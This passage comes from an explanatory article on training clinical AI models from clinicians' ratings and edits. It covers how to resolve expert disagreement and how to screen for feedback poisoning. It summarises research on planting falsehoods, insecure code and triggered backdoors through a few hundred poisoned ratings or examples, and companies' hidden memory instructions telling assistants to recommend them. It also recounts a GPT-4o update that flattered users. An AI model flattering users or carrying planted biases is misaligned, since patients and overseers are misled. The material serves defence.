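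They also put each dilemma to 12 language models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent where physicians were divided. When physicians are evenly split, patients have some variety and the chance of a second opinion, but they may hear only one side if every clinic uses the same model.

### What each method does with a split

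Suppose three psychiatrists rate three answers to a man who tells a chatbot that life isn't worth living. In answer A, the chatbot gives him a crisis line number and ends the conversation. In answer B, it asks what has happened and offers to keep talking. In answer C, it asks a short question and gives him the number.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Average | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
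| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 2 |
| Answer B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Answer C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |

C has the highest average, although it is nobody's first choice. A wins a majority vote. Which result is better depends on why Expert 3 disagreed, which we can't tell from the numbers alone. She may have read the scale upside down, in which case all three experts think A deserves a 5. She may have noticed that the man had already called the crisis line that morning. She may work where such calls often lead to a police visit. Or she may believe that ending the conversation teaches people not to confide in anyone.

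**Averaging** works well when experts are trying to measure the same thing and their errors are independent. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared AI raters of counselling sessions with the average of eight to ten human experts per session. They were careful to call this average a professional standard of comparison and not an error-free one. A standard formula shows how much averaging helps:

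reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one expert's ratings and k is the number of experts. For the psychiatrists' overall figure of 0.269, averaging three ratings gives 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Nine similar psychiatrists would reach 0.77, which is usually considered excellent. For boundaries, reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists. Even then, the developer would have a precise measurement of the average opinion, which might be a compromise that no psychiatrist would defend.

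**Majority vote** is good at removing occasional mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) settled most of its labels by pooling physicians' ratings of whether answers were correct. But a vote ignores how strongly people feel. In the example, it selects A even if Expert 3's rating of 1 means A could kill someone. It also needs at least three voters to settle a disagreement, and 94% of HealthBench cases had exactly two.

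Ordinary preference learning also aggregates opinions, though the developer may not realise it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied models that learn a single score for each answer from people whose differences are hidden from the model. They proved that, if the comparisons cover all pairs of answers evenly, the scores rank the answers as a Borda count would, a voting method that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

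In the example, two of the three experts prefer A to B and two prefer A to C, so A wins 67% of its comparisons. C wins 50% and B wins 33%. Preference learning therefore favours A, even though C has the highest average rating.

A Borda count can also change with the list of options. Suppose the developer adds two slightly worse versions of C, which all three experts rank just below C itself. A still wins 67% of its comparisons. C beats both new answers every time, so its share rises to 75% and it overtakes A, although no expert has changed their mind about A or C. Clinicians' edits are even less systematic, since each one compares only the draft with its replacement. What the model learns depends partly on what it happened to draft. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that the developer can spot hidden disagreement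 when the range is wide.

**Reliability models** estimate how far to trust each expert. The best known comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's, and uses these answers to estimate how often each expert gives each possible label when a given answer is correct. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the experts who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

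Suppose one expert with an estimated accuracy of 90% says a note contains an error, while two others, each with an estimated accuracy of 60%, say it doesn't. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the odds of an error are 9 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the method gives an 80% probability of an error even though most of the experts saw none. The method is useful for finding careless reviewers.

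The method assumes that every item has one true answer, so it treats a principled minority as inaccurate. If Expert 3 regularly dislikes what the others like, it can learn to reverse her ratings and count her "poor" as evidence that an answer is good. Reversing her ratings would make sense if she had read the scale upside down, but not if she objected on principle.

**Adjudication by a panel** lets experts explain themselves, which can expose slips and missing facts that no formula would find. It is slow, though, and junior members may defer to senior ones. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussions produce conformity instead of independent judgment. The record should therefore keep the original ratings, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper also advises checking a random sample of agreements, because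 both sides may have made the same mistake.

**A stated jury** makes the choice of experts explicit. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate an item. The developer then specifies a jury, for example four emergency doctors, four psychiatrists and four family doctors, and the software draws matching people from the data and combines their predicted ratings. They developed the method in response to disputes over toxic online comments. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

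In the example, a jury with two members who think like Expert 1 and one who thinks like Expert 3 chooses A, and a jury with those numbers reversed chooses B. The jury doesn't make the decision less political, but outsiders can see who is on it and object. The drawbacks are that the developer needs many ratings from each person, and that a juror's predicted answer may differ from what the real person would say.

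**A separate model or setting for each group** allows both sides to be right. Often the developer only needs to tell a shared model which specialty or jurisdiction it is working in. Separate models divide the data, leaving small specialties with very little. The developer should also check that the groups want different answers. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement rates for questions from 26 specialties and found no reliable difference between any two, but disagreement rates are weak evidence of whether the specialties want different answers.

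**Telling users that experts disagree** works better for advice than for records. A chatbot can tell a patient that doctors disagree about a treatment and explain why. A clinical note needs a single final wording, although the AI scribe could offer two before the clinician signs. Disclosing disagreement makes answers longer and can make a simple mistake look like a legitimate expert view.

A model could instead reproduce the split among doctors, hedging in 55% of similar notes if 55% of doctors would. Chandak and colleagues describe this as a recognised form of pluralism. It seems a poor choice for clinical notes, because two patients with the same symptoms would get different wording by chance.

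### A decision rule

Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions where disagreement indicates an error from questions where experts can reasonably disagree. For example, there is a right answer to whether a note kept the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care, but there may not be one to whether the note is complete enough. A developer can make this distinction for each criterion before collecting any ratings, then test any remaining disagreements in the order below.

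| Source of disagreement | What points to it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The expert changes the answer on a second look, or concedes a clear error | Correct it by majority vote, a reliability model or adjudication, and train on the corrected version |
| Missing information | Agreement rises when experts receive the missing facts | Supply the facts and ask again. If the model won't have them either, train it to ask or to leave the point open |
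| Difference of setting | Experts agree within a specialty, jurisdiction or client's business but not between them | Give the model the setting as an input, or keep separate settings |
| Difference of principle | Experts with the same facts and setting stand by their answers and give consistent reasons | Don't average. Disclose the split, leave the choice to the user, or name a jury and publish its membership |

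The order of the tests matters because the earlier ones take less work and are less contentious. A developer who starts by assuming that the experts disagree on principle may preserve a simple mistake, such as a misread dose, as if it were a legitimate view.

When the developer can't tell why experts disagree, the safest course is to leave the disputed edits out of the shared model's training data and let each clinician keep a personal setting. This still favors the wording the model already tends to use. When the dispute is about suicide or another emergency, personal settings aren't enough, and the system should refer the case to a person, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for the items experts disagree on most.

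## Screening for feedback poisoning

The tests for sorting out disagreement assume that the experts mean what they say. Feedback poisoning is deliberately giving false or slanted feedback to change how the model treats everyone. People who do this will stand by their ratings no matter how often a developer asks again, so they are easy to mistake for experts with firm principles.

The weakest attacker worth planning for has an ordinary account and can write prompts and rate the answers, but can't see the training data, change the code or write the text the model learns from. Anyone who uses a chat tool with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons has this much access. A clinician who edits notes has more power, because an edit can put their own words into the training data.

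### Three explanations for the same ratings

Suppose an AI vendor notices that 100 recent ratings all favour answers that recommend one brand of blood thinner. A saboteur could have used fake accounts to produce them, hoping to harm patients or embarrass the vendor. They could also come from people with a stake in the answer, such as doctors who consult for the drug's maker, or from a kidney clinic whose doctors sincerely think the drug is safest for their patients. People rating a legal research tool could also have a stake in its answers. A litigant might want it to play down an awkward precedent, and a software company might want it to praise the company's product.

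A saboteur, paid consultants rating a drug, and a kidney clinic can each produce many similar ratings on one topic from a few accounts, so a statistical filter may flag all three. The vendor should block the saboteur, exclude the consultants' ratings of that drug, and treat the clinic's ratings as reflecting a different setting. To tell the three apart, someone has to find out who the raters are and ask for their reasons. Even then, the vendor may not be able to tell whether a consultant's ratings are biased, since a paid consultant can also sincerely believe in the drug.

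Companies already try to influence what AI recommends. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported more than 50 hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries that told AI assistants to trust the company or recommend it first. These instructions targeted individual users' saved memory, so they show that companies have a motive but not that anyone has poisoned a shared model. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight possible attacks on medical AI and labels them all as projections, not documented incidents.

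### What an ordinary account could change

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage an attacker could do with only prompts and ratings. They trained two small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary feedback. Their main figures come from one of the models, Zephyr.

Before training, the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal over a true one 5% of the time. After training on 2,000 items, 200 of them poisoned, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoned items. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the poisoning.

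These percentages come from a choice between two statements, where guessing would give 50%. A model that picks the falsehood 51% of the time no longer reliably picks the right answer, but it hasn't clearly adopted the wrong one. The false facts rarely appeared when the researchers asked open questions, as a real user would. With training sets of up to 5,000 items, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to its original answers. When the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 items, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers.

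The training method also made a large difference. The results above come from KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the researchers repeated the imaginary animal experiment with DPO, a form of preference learning, the model gave the false answer in only 11% of the forced choices and 5% of the open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below the 65% found with KTO. They also tested only a few topics and couldn't test the safeguards that commercial developers may have. Their experiments show that users can plant a falsehood in a small model through ordinary ratings, but not how hard it would be to do this to a commercial model.

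The result for code is more worrying. When 200 of the 2,000 items were poisoned, the model used an insecure pattern in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to give it a new belief. If so, professional norms may be more vulnerable than facts. A model can already write both "low suspicion for lupus" and "it's not lupus", and it can already name every brand of blood thinner. The experiments didn't test cases like these, though.

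People who can edit may also be more dangerous than people who can only rate. When the researchers put false statements into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of forced choices and repeated it in 93% of open answers. Editing gives a clinician more control over the training data than rating does, but less than the researchers had, because the clinician writes the new text but not the transcript it goes with. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) showed in *FDI* that users' edits can carry poisoned feedback into AI coding assistants, and found existing defences ineffective.

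### Why honest feedback may not drown it out

A few hundred false corrections could affect a model even when the vendor has a million honest ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

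Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned items. Hillel and colleagues saw the same pattern with ratings. An alarm that goes off only when suspicious feedback exceeds a fixed share of the total, such as 1%, is therefore risky, because the same share allows more poisoned items through as the data grow.

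Souly and colleagues let their attacker write whole training examples, mostly to teach simple behaviours. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through after pretraining. There is also contrary evidence from an earlier experiment on preference data by other researchers, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

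Adding clean data can make poisoning worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

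The original lists gave the model no way to tell whether Michael or the task of listing numbers went with the hidden German habit. Training tied the habit to the task, which doesn't come up in normal conversation. The ordinary lists showed that the same task without Michael didn't go with the habit, so training tied it to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for how strongly the habit then appears:

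strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match in everything except the trigger. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 76% if they match closely, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated. The formula is only a rough guide, and it can't explain why very large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes worked on their own.

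The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction to game it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7% when they mixed clean examples into the training data. All of these experiments used small models, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves. The effect also requires a feature that distinguishes the poisoned examples. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, the German disappeared.

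To test a suspicious batch of feedback, a developer should train one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the batch, then compare them. Testing the batch alone isn't enough, because a model trained only on it may look harmless. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify the source, such as a hospital's own template, though they haven't tested this. Removing these features conflicts with telling the model which specialty it is working in, because a label that lets it learn cardiologists' norms also lets it associate slanted feedback from cardiologists with that label.

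### Rules that don't reward lying

Some ways of combining feedback reward exaggeration. Suppose five clinicians rate from 0 to 10 how strongly an AI's drafts should recommend a drug. Four answer 2, 3, 4 and 5. The fifth consults for the drug's maker and thinks the answer is 6. If everyone is honest, the average is 4, but the consultant can raise it to 4.8 by answering 10. The median, or middle answer, is 4 either way, so the consultant gains nothing by exaggerating.

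*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same general point about averages and medians. It also proves that, for all but simple problems, no rule can prevent manipulation while treating all participants alike and meeting a few other basic conditions.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this theory to training. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. None of the existing methods they examined is strategyproof, and they proved that under one of them a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad.

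Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards lying, can do k times worse than the best possible model, measured by the raters' average satisfaction. With 20 raters, they could get a twentieth of the satisfaction the best model would give them. The proof relies on a classic result that any voting rule under which lying never helps must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Under either kind of rule, the outcome can go against what nearly everyone wants. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

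Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining error. Under some further assumptions, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater judges more examples, roughly halving when the number of examples quadruples. With enough raters and examples, the result also approaches the best possible model. But the method needs many judgments from each person, and a doctor who edits ten notes doesn't provide enough.

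A perfectly strategyproof rule removes the reward for exaggerating, but it would still count the consultant's honest 6, and a doctor with a conflict of interest may not need to exaggerate. The protection also holds only if each person has one account. If the consultant opens two more accounts and answers 10 from all three, the median rises from 4 to 5.

### Checking who is behind an account

No formula can fully solve the problem of fake accounts. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami studied systems that recommend products or articles based on users' ratings. They proved that any system that limits the damage from a given number of fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard some information from every genuine rater. The loss grows slowly with the number of fakes, but a system that could withstand unlimited fakes would have to discard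 all the information that genuine raters provide.

This is a strong argument for verifying identity. A vendor can check a medical licence or bar membership, or accept feedback only through a hospital's or law firm's login. Verification is easier for professional tools than for public chatbots, since most users of professional tools have an employer who knows them.

But verification checks only whether a user is a doctor. The consultant in the example would pass, and so would someone using a colleague's unlocked computer. Abtahi and colleagues consider insiders the most realistic threat, because hospital staff already have legitimate access to the systems that collect training data. In their most far-fetched scenario, hired people pose as patients and give scripted histories, so that even genuine, honest clinicians sign slanted notes. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario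 and know of no precedent.

### Capping each account's influence

Capping the feedback counted from each account forces an attacker to control more accounts. If the developer counts at most five ratings per account, an attacker needs 20 accounts to get 100 ratings counted. If the developer also counts at most 50 ratings per institution, those accounts must come from at least two institutions. Caps can also make the data more representative, but caps meant to stop an attacker may need to be much tighter than that purpose requires.

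A tight cap can discard the feedback the developer most needs. Suppose a hospital network has one specialist in adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the body makes too little of the hormone cortisol. She tells patients to double their hydrocortisone when they are ill, but the AI scribe keeps writing that they should stop it, a mistake that could kill someone. Nobody else in the network gives this advice often enough to notice the error. She rejects 60 such drafts in a year, and the cap discards 55 of those rejections. If the developer also ignores any complaint that comes from fewer than three accounts, the other five are discarded too.

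| Ratings counted per account | Accounts an attacker needs for 100 ratings | Specialist's 60 rejections that count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |
| No cap | 1 | 60 |

No cap solves this, because an attack would also look like 60 nearly identical complaints from one account. But a reviewer can easily check the specialist's complaint by listening to a few of the recordings and confirming that she said "double". The developer can then fix the fault with its own test cases and training examples, so the number of times she complained no longer matters. The cap should therefore apply only to feedback that goes into training automatically, and a person should review any large cluster of safety complaints that exceeds it.

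Resnick and Sami propose a more flexible limit, in which raters earn influence. A new account starts with very little, gains more when its ratings make the system's predictions more accurate, and loses some when they make them less accurate. An account can never do more harm than the good it has already done plus a small allowance. The specialist could earn a large say this way, while an attacker would first have to give a lot of useful feedback. However, the method works only if the right answer turns up later. Recordings can settle what a doctor said about hydrocortisone, but nothing comparable settles how firmly a note should rule out lupus. The method also ignores the indirect effects of a false rating on later predictions.

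### Clusters, quarantine and test questions

Looking for clusters of similar feedback can expose a campaign spread over many accounts. Twenty new accounts that praise the same drug in the same week deserve a closer look. Several hundred established doctors who suddenly change the same dose might too, but they may have read a new guideline. An attacker willing to wait can also space feedback out until it looks ordinary. Abtahi and colleagues add that hospitals often avoid searching for patterns across identifiable patient records, even where the law allows it, because they fear breaking privacy law.

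A poisoning campaign can be harder to resist when honest raters are biased. Community Notes, the system on the social network X, shows users' corrections to posts if enough other users rate them helpful. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that helpful notes could be suppressed when between 5% and 19% of raters acted in bad faith. Fewer were generally enough when honest raters favoured their own group or disliked another. By analogy, a drug company could poison cardiologists' feedback more easily if many of them already favoured its product.

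A quarantine holds new feedback for a fixed number of weeks before anyone trains on it. During that time, a hospital may report a stolen password or a reviewer may notice a cluster of similar corrections. But Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgment rather than measurement, that poisoned feedback in a clinical model would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect because it looks like normal variation between doctors. A quarantine that long would also delay genuine safety fixes, so corrections that a reviewer has checked against the recording should be able to skip it.

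Developers can also ask the model the same fixed questions before and after training. If the share of answers recommending one blood thinner jumps from 30% to 50% without any new medical evidence, they should hold the release and look for the cause. The questions should concentrate on topics where someone stands to profit, and they complement the later tests of which norms the model follows. They will miss poisoning on topics nobody thought to include, and backdoors whose trigger isn't in the questions. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the new model with its earlier versions and with other vendors' models, and having clinicians investigate disagreements, though nobody has validated this method for detecting poisoning in clinical use.

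### Rolling back

Even without an attacker, feedback can harm a model in ways that good tests miss. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

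OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could act quickly because the fault was obvious and it still had an earlier version to return to. A slight preference for one blood thinner would be much harder to notice.

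After several months, going back to an old version of the model would also discard every good correction made since then. Retraining without the suspect feedback would be better, but the developer would need a record of which account supplied each item. If detection takes 6 to 12 months, Microsoft, which anonymises its scribe data within 90 days, may already have removed the link to the account. Giving each account a coded identifier and storing the key separately would preserve the link, but clinicians would have somewhat less privacy.

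Restoring the old model also doesn't change the notes that clinicians signed while the poisoned model was in use. Some of those notes will contain wording that the poisoned model suggested and a busy doctor accepted, so the developer has to keep them out of the next training set too.

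## Turning corrections into a model update

After filtering, weighting and screening, a developer has a set of examples, each containing what the AI scribe received, the draft it wrote, and the text the clinician signed. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared three ways to train a model on such examples. The model can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the draft, or learn to write drafts that need less editing. Each method makes a different assumption about what people are doing when they edit.

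### Three formulas for the same edit

In the formulas below, x is the model's input, y is its draft and y′ is the edited text. π(y | x) is the probability the model in training assigns to y given x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. There are n examples, indexed by i, and Σ sums over all of them.

Imitation is ordinary fine-tuning on the edited text:

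maximise (1 ÷ n) × Σ log π(yᵢ′ | xᵢ)

This assumes that the edited text is close to the best one possible. That assumption fails when people fix only part of a draft, for example when a hurried clinician corrects a dose and leaves a muddled paragraph below it. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for imitation includes an error that more data can't remove. If a user has at least a 20% chance of turning any given draft into the ideal text, the edited texts can still be up to 80% as far from the ideal as the drafts were, and a model that imitates the edited texts perfectly stays that far away.

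Preference learning compares the two texts. Misra and colleagues used DPO, whose loss for one example is:

margin = β × [log(π(y′ | x) ÷ π₀(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point, and a smaller β allows bigger changes. Training reduces the average loss over all examples.

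This method assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) showed how their method's guarantee depends on the size of the improvement. If each edit closes at least a tenth of the gap between the draft and the best possible text, the guarantee still holds but is ten times weaker than if each edit closed the whole gap. In their experiments, models learned faster from improved drafts than from the usual comparisons, in which the model writes both texts and someone picks one.

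Preference learning fails when an edit wouldn't improve the output for the next patient, such as an edit based on a lab value the model couldn't have known. It can also fail when the comparisons don't cover the kind of text the new model starts to write. A model trained on a thousand edits about hedging learns little about medication lists and could get worse at writing them.

The third method uses only the amount of editing. The cost c of a draft is the number of words a user inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the draft's length. The developer first trains a second model, f, to predict this cost from the input and the draft:

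minimise (1 ÷ n) × Σ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)²

The developer then trains the main model to write drafts with a low predicted cost:

minimise the average of f(x, y) + β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Since f may be wrong about unfamiliar drafts, Misra and colleagues replace f in their theory with the highest cost consistent with the data. They didn't test this method because it was too hard to implement.

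The number of words a doctor changes in a draft clinical note often doesn't measure how bad the draft was, though training a model to minimise edits assumes it does. Correcting a dose from 50 milligrams to 5 changes one word and may save a life, while rewriting a paragraph in the doctor's preferred style can change forty words.

The formulas also treat an untouched draft differently. Imitation trains the model to copy it like any other signed text. In preference learning, y and y′ are identical, so the margin is always zero and the model learns nothing. The cost method gives the draft a cost of zero, the best possible score, even if the clinician signed it without reading it. A developer who doubts that clinicians read their drafts therefore has good reason to choose preference learning.

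### One preference step, worked through

In the chest-pain example, y is "chest pain due to acid reflux" and y′ is "chest pain, probably reflux, cardiac cause not excluded". Before training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the edited text and −1 for the draft. The edited text is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as it was at the start, and the draft is about 0.37 times as likely. With β at 0.1:

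margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3

loss = −log σ(0.3) = −log 0.574 ≈ 0.55

The next update pushes the log-probability of the edited text up and that of the draft down, both with weight β × σ(−margin), or about 0.043 here. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already gets right have less effect. The opening words "chest pain" are the same in both texts and cancel out, so training concentrates on the words that follow.

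The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 for the edited text and −4 for the draft would also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, even though both texts would have become less likely than at the start. The model would then be writing something else more often. A developer can't tell what from the loss alone and has to read the new model's drafts.

### Combining the methods

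Misra and colleagues tested imitation, preference learning and two combinations on email writing and summarisation. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts. Another language model simulated the users, editing the drafts to match a hidden list of style preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A thorough user applied the whole list every time, while a partial user applied only some of it. Each type of user supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training, and the final test always used the thorough user.

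One combination trains a single model on the sum of the imitation and preference formulas. The other trains several models separately and chooses between them during use. For each request, it picks the model whose outputs have needed the least editing on average so far, with an adjustment that favors models it has tried less often.

The table gives the average amount of editing per word of draft, so lower is better. A score of 0.54 means about 54 changes for every 100 words.

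| Method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user | Largest gap from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both formulas in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

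The results for summaries fit the theory quite well. Imitation helped a lot when the training data came from thorough users and hardly at all when it came from partial ones. Preference learning did better than imitation with partial users, but with thorough users it made the summaries worse than they were before training. This may be partly because models trained with preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output.

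Misra and colleagues favour choosing between models because this method had the smallest worst-case gap. But its lead over the single combined model was only 0.003, far less than the variation between runs, and it didn't come first in any of the four settings. The pattern was much the same when they used a different language model to simulate the user. There is stronger evidence that combining imitation and preference learning was usually safer than using either alone.

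These results are only a rough guide to clinical notes. The simulated users had a fixed ideal, never overlooked an error and cared about style, so nothing in the experiment resembled a missing lab result. Choosing the model that people edit least would also be risky in a hospital, because that favours models whose errors clinicians don't notice.

### Learning from follow-up messages

A user may reply "shorter please, and leave out the family history" without supplying a corrected text. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's own reaction to such a message as the training signal. They call this self-distillation because the model with the message in its context serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

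The software shows the model the conversation again, this time with the user's follow-up added as a hint. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It goes through the original answer piece by piece and calculates how much the hint changes the probability of each piece:

signal for piece i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier pieces) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier pieces)

Here o is the follow-up message and yᵢ is one piece of the original answer, usually a word or part of one. If the first words about family history had a probability of 0.4 without the follow-up and 0.1 with it, their signal is log 0.25, or about −1.4. Training makes pieces with a negative signal less likely and pieces with a positive signal more likely. When the follow-up had nothing to do with the answer, as when someone received an email draft and then asked for 27 times 4, the signals were close to zero.

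Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. Qwen3-8B still improved a little on AlpacaEval and instruction following when trained on randomly chosen conversations. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the conversations halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, partly because older and weaker models had written some of those answers.

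The method also adapted quickly to individual simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the new model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon switched to the opposite style.

That speed is useful for personal settings but worrying for a shared model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model. It also doesn't separate grounded feedback from ungrounded feedback. If a doctor replies "her potassium came back at 2.9", the model will presumably assign a lower probability to "check electrolytes" with that message in its context. Training would then discourage a sensible instruction because the doctor learned something after the visit.

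The rewriting method of Jin and colleagues does produce a second text, the model's rewrite of its original answer. The method treats the rewrite as y′ and the original as y, then applies the preference formula above with a summary of the user's known tastes added to x. In comparisons scored by an AI judge that simulated the user's view, a model trained this way beat the original ChatGPT answers 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training.

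But much of that gain didn't depend on what users wrote. The model reached 46.3% when it trained on new answers it had written without seeing the feedback or its earlier attempt, so the content of the feedback added about 6 of the 20 points. On AlpacaEval it added almost nothing (35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without).

Filtering made a larger difference. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. With this filtering, training on rewrites improved results by 23.4 points on the user-based tests and 17.7 on standard ones, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The reward model was trained on other people's preferences, so users' rewrites influenced the result only where they matched those preferences. Data from 1,268 users also produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten users, which supports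 collecting corrections from more clinicians rather than more corrections from each.

### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more sceptical. They took the original requests from conversations in which users had complained, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer them again with and without the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models on the new answers.

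The content of the complaints mostly helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. One model's score rose from 5.77 to 6.32 with complaints from WildChat. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, the content of the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons, at worst from 51.66 to 31.80. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

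Praise was unreliable too. Some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, so a developer who rewarded every answer that users praised would also reward harmful ones.

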